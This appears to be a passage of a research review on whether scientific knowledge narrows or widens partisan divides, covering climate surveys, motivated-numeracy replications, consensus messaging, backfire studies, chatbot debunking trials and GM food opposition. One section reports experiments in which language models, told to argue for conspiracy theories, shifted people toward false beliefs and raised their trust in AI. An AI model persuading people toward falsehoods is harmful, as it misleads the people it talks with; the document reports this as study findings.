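Kahan thought that the usual question about climate change had the same fault. Among people with average science scores, nearly 80% of liberal Democrats and under 20% of conservative Republicans said that the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. Among people who scored one standard deviation higher, the figures were 90% and 13%. People's ratings of climate risk correlated with their political outlook about as strongly as their party correlated with their ideology (0.65 and 0.64, ignoring the sign). Kahan therefore saw asking people about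 global warming as another way of asking which side they were on.

To measure knowledge separately, Kahan wrote a climate quiz that mostly asked what climate scientists believe. Some of the correct answers made climate change sound dangerous and others did not, so nobody could score well just by being worried or skeptical.

Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on this quiz. Large majorities of both knew that scientists expect coastal flooding, and a person with an average score had about an 80% chance of naming carbon dioxide as the gas that raises temperatures. But about 80% of liberal Democrats and 70% of conservative Republicans wrongly thought that scientists expect global warming to cause more skin cancer. Only about one person in ten with an average score knew that melting the ice at the North Pole would not raise sea levels, because floating ice displaces as much water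 frozen as melted. Most people in both parties seem to have answered from a general impression that scientists consider climate change dangerous.

Quiz scores rose with general science ability equally on the left and the right, but were unrelated to whether people believed that humans were warming the planet. Among the people who knew most about what climate scientists think, left and right were furthest apart on whether the scientists' conclusions were true.

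This changed the identity account. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Climate science literacy, critical reasoning, and independent thinking*, Kahan prefers a "dualist" view, in which people who protect their group still know what scientists have found. They also know what their group believes, and they give whichever answer the occasion calls for. On this view, a lesson can fully teach people the science without changing whether they accept it.

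A more ordinary explanation is that a conservative who gives different answers to "What do climate scientists believe?" and "What is true?" may distrust the scientists, as the sheep farmers of Cumbria did. Kahan's evidence against this is that people on both sides usually say the scientific consensus supports their view, so few see themselves as rejecting science. But he also suspects that questions about the consensus measure allegiance, which would make the answers poor evidence about trust.

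### Six issues compared

Evolution and climate change might be unusual. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked at six issues in the General Social Survey, a large, regular survey of Americans, using data from 2006 and 2010. They measured education in three ways: the highest level a person had completed, whether the person had taken science courses at school and college, and a science quiz. For each measure, they tested whether more educated people were more divided by politics and whether they were more divided by religion, making six tests per issue. The last column below gives the number of tests in which the division was wider among the more educated, at the 1% significance level they used.

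| Issue | People | What divided opinion | Tests with a wider division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | Politics and religion | 5 of 6 |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | Politics and religion | 5 of 6 |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | Politics and religion | 4 of 6 |
| Climate change | 141 | Politics | 2 of 6 |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | Religion | 0 of 6 |
| Genetically modified food | 835 | Neither | 0 of 6 |

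None of the 36 tests found a significantly narrower division among the more educated, which is evidence against the idea that education settles these disputes. The climate result is weak by itself because it comes from only 141 people, but the pattern for stem cells and evolution comes from much larger samples.

The deficit model fits the two issues at the bottom of the table better. People with higher quiz scores were more favorable to nanotechnology and, less clearly, to genetically modified food, whatever their politics. This is compatible with Kahan's theory if these issues have not become signs of group membership. People with more confidence in the scientific community were also more likely to accept its findings on all six issues, regardless of their education or group.

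Drummond and Fischhoff could not tell why divisions were wider among more educated people. Educated people may be better at defending what they want to believe, as Kahan argues. They may instead gain confidence faster than knowledge, and so take more extreme positions. Or they may just be more likely to have heard which side their party or church has taken, which requires no skill with evidence. If this last explanation is correct, well-informed people would divide little over AI until political leaders publicly took opposing sides.

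Nanotechnology did not become the next climate change in these data, despite Gastil's forecast. Political views were not significantly related to opinions about it, and people who knew more about nanotechnology were no more divided than others. The last of these surveys came only a year after the experiment, but *Contested science* (2021) also found less polarization over nanotechnology than over climate change. After seeing evidence, 8.8% of its participants moved further toward the view they already held about nanotechnology, compared with 11.9% for climate change. The religious division over nanotechnology did not widen with education. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest this was because some religious groups had taken positions on it but had not publicized them enough for most people to know, however well educated.

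## 2014 to 2026: retests of the claim that knowledge widens divisions

The skin-cream experiment by Kahan and colleagues found that people read a table of numbers more accurately when the right answer suited their political side, and the best later study found the same. The experiment also found that this bias was larger among people who were good with numbers, a pattern psychologists call "motivated numeracy". Most attempts to reproduce this second result have failed. The second result matters more for the deficit model than the first, because if skill does not make people more partisan, there is less reason to fear that teaching people will widen their divisions.

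### Repeating the skin-cream experiment

One large retest is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues. In a preregistered study, researchers record their plan in advance so they cannot later pick the analysis with the most exciting result. According to Yu and Opfer's *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024), the study had 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numeracy to strengthen political bias.

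Smaller studies had already had similar results. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people favored congenial answers, but that more numerate people did not do so more than others. Kahan wrote to them that calling this a failed replication was misleading, because their sample differed from the original in size and in how much people varied in numeracy and ideology. In *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018), on Andrew Gelman's blog, he complained more broadly about people announcing failures based on "massively underpowered" studies.

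Kahan had a point, because a smaller study could easily miss a real effect. Showing that one group is more biased than another takes far more people than showing that people are biased at all, and the original estimate of the extra bias was already imprecise. That imprecision is also a reason to doubt the original estimate, since the true effect could be much smaller than the 20 points Kahan's team reported.

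Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed a retest to meet this objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel and checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. Each person saw the original numbers applied to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

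People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped people just as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones (coefficients of 0.110 and 0.111), whereas in the original experiment it had helped mainly with welcome ones.

On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was reversed. A welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 points among people with below-median numeracy and by only 2 points among the rest. This resembles the invented case in the first section where knowledge removes the division. But the difference was not statistically significant, and only about 470 people saw the gun table if participants were split evenly across the topics. The pooled result from all five topics is much more reliable.

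Stagnaro and colleagues also count ten earlier attempts by other teams, with one success, six failures and three mixed results. The success was an Australian study of climate change. The tally is rough, since Stagnaro and colleagues class the study by Persson and colleagues as mixed, while Persson and several of the same researchers later described it as a failure to find support for motivated numeracy.

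That later description comes from *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), in which Maguire, Persson and colleagues applied the task to the pandemic. In October 2020 they showed 1,500 Americans tables about lockdowns, masks, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted. Republicans and Democrats did about equally well on every table, so there was no political bias that numeracy could strengthen.

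People's existing beliefs about COVID-19 apparently had a large effect on how they read one table, which the team had designed to be politically neutral. It compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with flu had a dry cough. When the numbers showed more coughing with COVID-19, 84% of people read them correctly. When the team swapped the columns, so that the same numbers showed less coughing with COVID-19, 91% got it wrong.

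Yu and Opfer found something similar among 1,000 people recruited online. Numeracy seemed to strengthen people's bias toward what they already thought, as much about skin cream as about guns, but it did not strengthen bias toward their party. Most people had expectations even about the supposedly neutral skin cream, with 57% expecting a new cream to make a rash worse and 38% expecting it to help.

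I would not rely heavily on this result. Yu and Opfer had not planned the analysis in advance, and their averages on the skin-cream question are the reverse of what bias should produce. People were right 37% of the time when the data matched their expectation and 61% of the time when the data contradicted it. Stagnaro and colleagues looked in their better sample for the same link between numeracy and prior belief and did not find it.

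### Seventeen issues

A table of invented numbers is a narrow test. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2023), Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres returned to surveys and covered far more topics than Kahan had. They asked two samples of Americans, of 691 and 1,018 people, about 17 scientific claims, all of which a separate group had judged politically divisive. Some claims concerned topics familiar from earlier research, such as global warming and evolution, and others concerned nuclear power, acupuncture, detoxing, the heritability of IQ and the gender wage gap.

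Most of the issues did not strongly divide the parties. Party correlated above 0.2 with opinion in both samples on only two issues, global warming and whether biological sex can be ambiguous. Opinions on the others varied widely, but mostly within the parties.

A 12-question quiz on basic science predicted opinion more consistently. The team reported that people who scored higher were significantly more likely to take the scientific side in 23 of 34 tests (17 issues in two samples), and were not significantly less likely to in any test. The correlations were modest, mostly between 0.1 and 0.25. When all 17 issues were combined, accepting the science correlated at about 0.36 with knowledge and about 0.15 with political ideology, ignoring the sign.

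That last comparison understates the effect of ideology, because liberals leaned toward the scientific answer on some issues and conservatives on others, and these effects partly cancel out in a combined score. On the four issues where the team expected liberals to be closer to the science (global warming, evolution, the Big Bang and sex), ideology had a clearly larger effect (0.46 and 0.32 in the two samples) than knowledge (0.18 and 0.20). On the other 13 issues, knowledge had the larger effect.

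To test the identity account, the team scored each person's reasoning by combining trick questions like the one about the bat and ball, a scale of openness to contrary evidence, and a measure of how readily they judged randomly generated sentences to be profound. The table shows how that score correlated with accepting the science in each party, for six of the issues.

| Issue | Democrats, first sample | Republicans, first sample | Democrats, second sample | Republicans, second sample |
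|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Evolution | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| The Big Bang | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Vaccines | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Genetically modified food | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Nuclear power | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Better reasoners in the two parties moved in significantly opposite directions in only three of the 34 tests, the top three issues in the second sample. On vaccines and modified food, better reasoners in both parties were clearly more likely to accept the science, as the deficit model predicts.

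Three out of 34 is weaker evidence against Kahan than it sounds, because the standard was strict. In the first section's equation, knowledge pushes the two groups in opposite directions only if *d* is larger than *b*, but the gap between them can widen whenever *d* is above zero. Pennycook and colleagues found that reasoning and party interacted on 12 of the 17 issues, usually because reasoning mattered in one party and not in the other. They count this as weak evidence at best, since a group can show no correlation for many reasons. That is fair for acupuncture, where the party in which reasoning mattered switched between samples, but it seems too harsh for global warming, where the gap widened in both samples.

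Kahan's theory also did not predict that people would divide over issues that don't signal group membership, such as acupuncture, and most of the 17 issues apparently don't. Pennycook and colleagues reply that nobody can know which issues are political without checking, and that people had assumed these were. The theory may be right about a few famous issues and still be a poor guide to the average scientific controversy.

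Pennycook and colleagues conclude that educators should go on teaching basic science. Their evidence for this has the same weaknesses as the older surveys, since it is correlational and the figures for science knowledge are averages over both parties. (The comparison by party used the reasoning score, not the quiz.)

### Asking people to think like partisans

The same team then ran two experiments on climate change, with 808 and 911 people in the final analyses. Each participant rated six short arguments from 0 to 100, three for human-caused climate change and three against. The team told half of them to "view the information through a political lens" and that they would have to explain their party affiliation afterwards. If good reasoners use their skill to defend their party, a stronger political motive should make them more partisan.

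Without the instruction to use a political lens, people who did better on the trick questions were more partisan. The gap between a person's ratings of congenial and uncongenial arguments was wider among those who got every question right than among those who got none right, by 25 points in one experiment and 32 in the other. With the instruction, these differences were only about 9 and 5 points, because it made weaker reasoners more partisan and stronger ones less so. The instruction's effect was marginally significant in the first experiment (p = 0.08) and clearly significant in the second (p = 0.002).

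This is hard to explain on the identity account, but the instruction may not have worked as intended. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people who noticed their political bias may have suppressed it. A researcher's instruction is also a poor substitute for the fear of losing friends, which Kahan thinks affects people without their noticing. If he is right, the group that got no instruction already had that motive, and its results are what he would expect.

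On climate change, good reasoners from the two parties tend to disagree more than poor reasoners do. Kahan's team found this pattern in 2010, and it appeared again in these surveys and experiments. Researchers still dispute whether a wish to stay loyal to the group causes it.

### Disagreement without a motive

Druckman and McGrath (2019) reviewed the climate studies in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* and thought a different theory fitted them equally well. In that theory, people are all trying to get the facts right but differ in which evidence they find credible.

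Suppose two people both give a claim a 50% chance of being true. One thinks a certain source is right 80% of the time, and the other thinks it is right 40% of the time. The source now asserts the claim. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, tells each of them to multiply the odds by the chance that the source would assert the claim if it were true, divided by the chance that it would assert it if it were false:

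- For the trusting person, 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.
- For the distrustful person, 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3. Even odds become 2 to 3, a probability of 40%.

The two agreed before they heard the evidence and are 40 points apart afterwards, even though neither cares what the answer is and both did the arithmetic correctly.

The example can also reproduce the pattern that Kahan attributes to motive. If the two people hear three independent assertions from sources like this one, the trusting person reaches 98% and the distrustful person falls to 23%. People who follow a subject closely hear more such assertions, so the best-informed people would disagree most.

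Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised a related problem for the table experiments, which is that people may misread an unwelcome table just because the result surprises them. Surprise does not justify the mistake under Bayes' rule, because they were asked what the study shows, not whether it is right. But people who expect a certain answer may stop checking as soon as they seem to have found it, as nearly everyone did with the dry cough.

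Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of party loyalty from that of prior belief by asking people beforehand what they believed. Holding those beliefs constant reduced the effect of a politically welcome answer only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior belief had its own effect of about 6 points. This is some of the better evidence that party loyalty affects people's reasoning, even though numeracy does not strengthen that effect. It isn't conclusive, because if the survey measured prior beliefs imprecisely, part of their effect would be wrongly attributed to party.

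### What defenders of the identity account reply

In a reply to the Bayesian objection that Maguire and colleagues quote, Kahan argues that motive is a "third variable" behind both the prior belief and the judgment of new evidence. In the example above, Kahan would ask why one person trusts the source only 40% of the time. If the reason is that the source belongs to the other side, loyalty had already lowered that person's trust before the calculation began. Researchers who hold prior beliefs constant are then removing part of the effect they want to measure.

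This is a good reply, but it makes the theory harder to test. Distrust can also come from experience, as it did for the Cumbrian sheep farmers, and a low trust rating looks the same in a survey whatever its cause.

Kahan set out the defenders' second argument in a post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2016). If people followed their group out of mental laziness, those who think hardest should do it least. In several studies they were the most polarized, on climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. This counts against the laziness explanation, but less against Druckman and McGrath's, in which careful and honest citizens could also end up with very different views. Pennycook and colleagues describe experiments in which making people deliberate longer over climate arguments did increase polarization, but mainly because people then relied more on what they already believed. The handgun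 evidence, at least from the table task, has not held up well.

In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) studied how analytic thinkers revise their political beliefs. Yu and Opfer list it among studies suggesting that better reasoners may be less biased about political topics.

Some philosophers doubt that the original result, even if reliable, would show motivated reasoning. *Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy* (2024) reconstructs Kahan's mechanism and finds "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning". Loyalty may explain why a numerate partisan rechecks an unwelcome answer, but the checking is sound. A partisan who likes the apparent answer stops too early, which is a failure to reason rather than a clever defense of the party. If this is correct, prompting people to check every answer should help, whereas on Kahan's view skilled partisans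 would find a way around the prompt.

### Separating motive from prior belief

One possible test compares how far people change their beliefs with how far they should under Bayes' rule. Researchers could first ask people how likely a claim is and how often its source is right. Somebody who gives the claim a 20% chance and thinks the source is right 80% of the time should move to 50% when the source asserts it. If people make that move for welcome claims but stay at 20% for unwelcome ones, neither their prior beliefs nor their stated trust in the source can explain the difference. The test would not detect any group loyalty that had already shaped the trust ratings, so a null result would not refute Kahan, but a positive result would be hard for the Bayesians to explain.

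Researchers could also vary participants' motives without changing the information they receive, for example by telling a random half that people from their own community will see their answers. Random assignment makes prior beliefs similar in the two halves, so if the half told this sides with its group more often, the social consequences of dissent are probably the reason. Researchers would still need to find out whether people had changed their minds or only what they were willing to say.

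In the more common experiment, researchers tell people where their party stands, but the results would not show whether people follow the party through reasoning or loyalty. By the same calculation as before, a voter who thinks the party is right 80% of the time, and who has no other information about a new issue, should go from 50% to 80% confidence in the party's position on learning it. A voter who adopted the position purely out of loyalty could give the same answer.

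## Experiments on whether facts change minds, 2010 to 2026

The gap between left and right on climate change is often wider among people who know more about science. Surveys can show this pattern, but not what would happen if someone taught the people who know less. Experiments can test this because researchers decide who learns what, usually at random. Many of these experiments concern climate change, but others cover genetically modified food, vaccines and AI risk.

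### Explaining the greenhouse effect

Knowing how the greenhouse effect works might give people a reason to think the planet is warming, while knowing an unrelated fact, such as that lasers do not focus sound waves, does not. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark first asked 270 people in San Diego to explain global warming. Only 12% said that gases in the atmosphere trap heat, and 3% named the greenhouse effect. Nobody gave the central point, that energy arrives from the sun largely as visible light but leaves the Earth as infrared light, which greenhouse gases absorb. Three-quarters wrongly blamed damage to the ozone layer. Yet 80% accepted that the planet was warming, so most of those who accepted it could not have said how it happens.

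Ranney and Clark then wrote a 400-word explanation of the mechanism of global warming. After 80 Berkeley students read it online, their average score on the mechanism rose from 3.8 to 6.5 out of 9, and their acceptance of global warming rose from 6.20 to 6.54 on a scale from 1 to 9. Among 38 adults recruited online, the mechanism score rose from 1.9 to 4.8 and acceptance from 6.3 to 6.6. The adults' gains in acceptance were unrelated to how conservative they were (a correlation of −0.03), and five of the eight most conservative moved toward acceptance.

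This partly supports the deficit model, since people learned a relevant fact and became more accepting. But a large gain in knowledge raised acceptance by only about a third of a point, while the two worldview groups in Kahan's survey were about five points apart on a similar scale. With 38 people, the true correlation with conservatism could be as large as 0.3 in either direction, so the experiment can't rule out some polarization.

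Seven surprising statistics about the climate, with no explanation of the mechanism, raised acceptance by a similar amount, from 6.4 to 6.8. Ranney and Clark then gave Berkeley students misleading statistics, such as ones based on a slight cooling between 1940 and 1975, and these lowered acceptance. People do change their views in response to facts, but the direction depends on which facts someone chooses to show them.

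### Telling people that scientists agree

A much shorter lesson is to tell people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Večkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tried this on 10,527 people recruited online. Beforehand, participants guessed on average that about 85% of scientists agreed. A random third then read the 97% message, another third read the same message and also that 88% agree that climate change is a crisis, and the remaining third read an unrelated message.

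The table compares people who read the simple 97% message with those who read the unrelated one. Effects are in standard deviations. The last column converts each effect into the share of informed people who would score above the average uninformed person, if answers follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval | Share above the uninformed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks scientists agree | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 | 68% |
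| Believes humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 54% |
| Believes the climate is changing | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 52% |
| Worries about climate change | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 52% |
| Supports public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 51% |

People who saw the message learned what scientists think, but their own beliefs, worry and support for policy changed little. Of these three, the effect was largest on belief and smallest on policy support, though the differences are too small to be sure of the order. Earlier pooled analyses found similar results, with an effect of 0.56 on perceived agreement and about 0.1 on people's own beliefs and worry.

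Supporters of these messages expect the effect to shrink at each step. Under their theory, the Gateway Belief Model, people who learn that scientists agree come to believe and worry more themselves, which leads them to support action. If each step passed on a fifth of the change (an invented figure), an effect of 0.47 would become about 0.09 on belief and 0.02 on policy support. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.02 would take about 39,000 people per group, and this trial had about 3,500. The trial can therefore rule out a large immediate effect on policy support but not a tiny one. The participants were also unusually young and educated, and many had little left to learn about the consensus.

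People on the right started further from the truth than people on the left and corrected their estimates slightly more. The larger correction seems to count against the identity account, but Večkalov and colleagues point out that if two people began with the same estimate, say 75%, the one on the left would probably move further. So right-leaning people did learn from the message, but they may have discounted it somewhat.

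Telling participants that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis did not further increase belief, worry or support for policy. One possible reason is that participants had already guessed that figure almost correctly. Another is that even slight visible disagreement among experts makes such messages less convincing. Even if the message had worked better, campaigners could not copy it for AI, because experts have no such consensus on catastrophic AI risk.

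### The backfire effect

If people protect their group's beliefs strongly enough, correcting a false belief could strengthen it. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this "backfire effect" in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave students a mock news story about a speech in which President George W. Bush appeared to suggest that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some versions added that an official investigation had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who did not. A correction to the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised revenue also backfired among conservatives.

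Even the original paper offered thin evidence for a backfire effect. Fewer than 400 students took part, and only some were conservative. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq test with different wording, the correction did not backfire among conservatives as a whole. A correction about stem cell research, aimed at liberals, did not backfire either.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for the backfire effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). Their five experiments covered 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and they chose partisan issues on which corrections would be expected to backfire. None of the corrections backfired, and people on both sides generally moved toward the facts, including when the facts embarrassed their own politicians.

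Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter in a study of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Trump's supporters became more accurate about crime rates after reading a fact-check of one of his speeches, but thought no less of him. As in the climate results, people accepted the fact but kept the attitude it was supposed to change.

The failure to find backfire removes one reason to fear that lessons will do harm, but it does not refute the theory of identity-protective cognition, because a person can discount unwelcome evidence and still move a little toward it. A sharper test is whether people move as far toward unwelcome evidence as toward welcome evidence.

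### Moving in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock has run and reanalyzed many experiments of this kind and collected them in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). People who began on opposite sides and received the same information tended to move in the same direction by similar amounts. In the first section's equation, *b* is above zero, *c* is large and *d* is close to zero. A campaign that raised concern by five points in both parties would leave the partisan gap unchanged.

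An older experiment had apparently shown the reverse. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both sides said they now held their original view more strongly. But the researchers had asked people how much their attitudes had changed instead of measuring the attitudes again. According to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, later researchers reproduced the self-reported change but could not find polarization in the attitudes themselves, which if anything moved closer together.

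Whether people moved by "similar amounts" depends partly on whether the change is measured in percentage points or in odds. Suppose one person gives a claim an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, and both regard some new evidence as three times as likely if the claim is true. Both should triple their odds, which takes the first to 92% and the second to 43%. The gap narrows from 60 points to 49, although both treated the evidence identically. If they had started at 20% and 5%, the same evidence would have taken them to 43% and 14%, widening the gap from 15 points to 29. A modest change in the gap between partisans may therefore be due more to this arithmetic than to group loyalty.

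In *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, Stagnaro and Amsalem (2025) gave some of their 1,011 participants a large set of facts for and against gun control, with a small incentive to learn them. These participants learned facts on both sides and became more moderate. The two sides moved toward each other rather than in parallel, probably because each already knew its own best facts, so most of the new ones favored the other side. In Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, by contrast, a balanced account drove people apart, but those participants read a short account of something most of them knew little about.

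These trials are easier to reconcile with the surveys than they first appear, because an experiment gives both sides the same information, while well-read partisans may otherwise rely on different sources. The trials show how shared information would affect partisans, but they don't measure whether partisans would choose to read it.

### Arguing with a chatbot

Belief in conspiracy theories is supposed to be especially hard to change, because many psychologists think it satisfies a need for certainty or belonging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that most corrections fail to answer the believer's own evidence. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why, then had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, argue against it in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes.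 A control group chatted with the model about something else.

On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first study, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, more than a quarter of the treated people ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The treatment also worked on theories that divide the parties. Among people who believed in fraud in the 2020 election, belief fell 10.6 points. Political orientation did not consistently change the effect, but people with less trust in institutions or in AI moved less. Belief fell only 5.8 points, with a margin of error nearly as large, among people who considered the theory most important to their view of the world.

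In June 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which attributes problems in the published data to inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows from a code-merging error. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data that September. The main analysis now covers 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20%. Nyhan, who co-wrote the backfire study, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

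Follow-up studies suggest that the arguments account for most of the effect. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations still worked when people thought they were talking to a human. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed in election fraud, using an AI to fact-check their claims. They also tailored some conversations to the person's values, as Kahan's theory would recommend, but this made no significant difference.

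A persuasive chatbot can also push people toward falsehood. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which models were told to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the person was unsure about. The models changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the false beliefs they had encouraged. So the fact that people were persuaded is no evidence that they learned something true.

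### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes, but some went back to people later, since a change that disappears in a week matters little for policy. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue with a chatbot posing as a member of one party or the other. People felt warmer toward the opposing party after a chatbot posing as one of its members agreed with them. Their own positions did not change, even when a chatbot posing as a member of their own party disagreed with them.

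| Experiment | First effect | Last measurement | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranney and Clark, 400 words | Acceptance up 0.34 points | About 4 days | 0.24 points |
| Ranney and Clark, 45 minutes of lessons on the mechanism | Knowledge up 0.9 points out of 4 | 34 days | 0.3 points |
| The same lessons with climate statistics | Knowledge up 1.1 points out of 4 | 34 days | 0.8 points |
| Stagnaro and Amsalem, gun facts | More moderate attitudes | 1 month | Still visible |
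| Kim and colleagues, partisan chatbot | Less hostility between parties | At least 4 weeks | Almost nothing |
| Costello and colleagues, first study | Conspiracy belief down 16.8 points | 2 months | No significant fading |

The four-day result for acceptance is only just significant on a one-sided test. The conspiracy result is more robust, because an effect of 12.7 points would remain even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their original belief.

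In the two chatbot experiments, people who argued about a conspiracy theory got specific answers to their own evidence, which they could remember the next time the subject came up, while those who met a pleasant opponent got a feeling about the other party that a month of ordinary politics would probably weaken. This is a guess, because nobody has compared the two directly, but newspaper opinion pieces also supply arguments and have lasting effects. In a 2018 study by Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby, opinion pieces moved readers in both parties by about half a point on a seven-point scale for at least a month. The pieces also persuaded a separate sample of elites, though slightly less, which is encouraging for anyone trying to brief lawmakers.

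### The same arguments from a suspect source

Most of the chatbot experiments took place before people had strong views on whether chatbots were politically biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how persuasive a chatbot is when people suspect it of bias. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried to talk each person out of one such belief.

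Before the conversation, a random quarter of participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party. Another quarter read this and some facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans). Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased, and the rest read nothing.

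With no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less (margin of error 16% to 40%). The milder partisan warning reduced the effect by 23%. The share of people who abandoned the belief altogether dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning made almost no difference, so people seem to have reacted to the suggestion that the chatbot favored the other side.

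ControlAI and other campaigners might find this somewhat reassuring, because nearly three-quarters of the effect remained after an unusually pointed attack on the messenger. But people had only one conversation and answered straight afterwards, so a politician who repeated the charge for months might reduce the effect more.

The results do not settle why the warning worked. People who got the strongest version wrote more and argued back more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison read as a sign of motivated reasoning. Yet the warning had no larger effect on committed partisans or on people who most disliked the other party, who should have the strongest motive to defend their group. It also worked when the mistaken belief went against the person's own party line. A careful reader with no group to defend would also have good reason to trust a source less and question it harder after learning that its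 training data were slanted.

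## Genetically modified food: strong opposition without a party divide

Scientists and the American public disagree more about genetically modified food than about climate change. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015, 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports that this 51-point gap was the widest on any issue in the survey.

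The public is more worried about genetically modified food than experts are, so the deficit model predicts that knowledge will reduce the worry. The model is more likely to be right here than on climate change, because Americans' views of modified food hardly follow party. Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least*, found no significant difference in opposition between liberals, moderates and conservatives, and Drummond and Fischhoff had earlier found no political division that widened with education.

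Many people also lack basic knowledge of genetics. *The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics* (2021) cites one survey in which only 57% of Americans knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes, and another in which 20% of Europeans thought that eating modified food could change a person's own genes. Either misconception gives people a reason to worry about modified food, and learning a single fact could remove it.

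In Europe, Green parties and environmental groups campaigned for bans, and eight European Union countries used a "safeguard clause" to keep out particular crops. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023) describes opponents' argument that the crops served only the economic interests of international food companies. The first modified foods sold in Europe did mainly benefit producers, according to *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops* (2025), and mad cow disease had already damaged trust in food safety. People could be suspicious for either of these reasons without misunderstanding genetics.

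An organized campaign does not necessarily divide the public into opposing groups. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019) reports that all but 9% of a French sample opposed genetic engineering. When nearly everyone holds an opinion, people can't infer much from it about which group someone belongs to.

### Confident opponents

Fernbach's team surveyed 501 Americans about genetically modified food in December 2017. People rated their opposition and concern from 1 to 7, then rated how well they understood modified food. They then took a test of 15 true-or-false statements about science, including five about genetics, such as "All plants and animals have DNA". A confident right answer earned three points, a confident wrong answer lost three, and less confident answers earned or lost fewer.

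The strongest opponents scored lowest on the test and rated their own understanding highest. The differences are smaller than the paper's title suggests. From no opposition to extreme opposition, the fitted test score drops by about eight points, the loss from changing fewer than three of the 15 answers from confidently right to unsure. Self-rated understanding rises by about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale. Opposition correlates with test scores at roughly −0.21 and with self-rated understanding at roughly 0.29.

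A correlation of −0.21 is still much stronger than the near-zero correlation for modified food in the meta-analysis by Allum and colleagues. The team got the same pattern when it counted answers as right or wrong, held education constant, or asked about gene therapy instead of food. Political identity made no difference to the relation between knowledge and opposition. In the first section's equation, *b* is not zero and *d* is about zero, as the deficit model requires.

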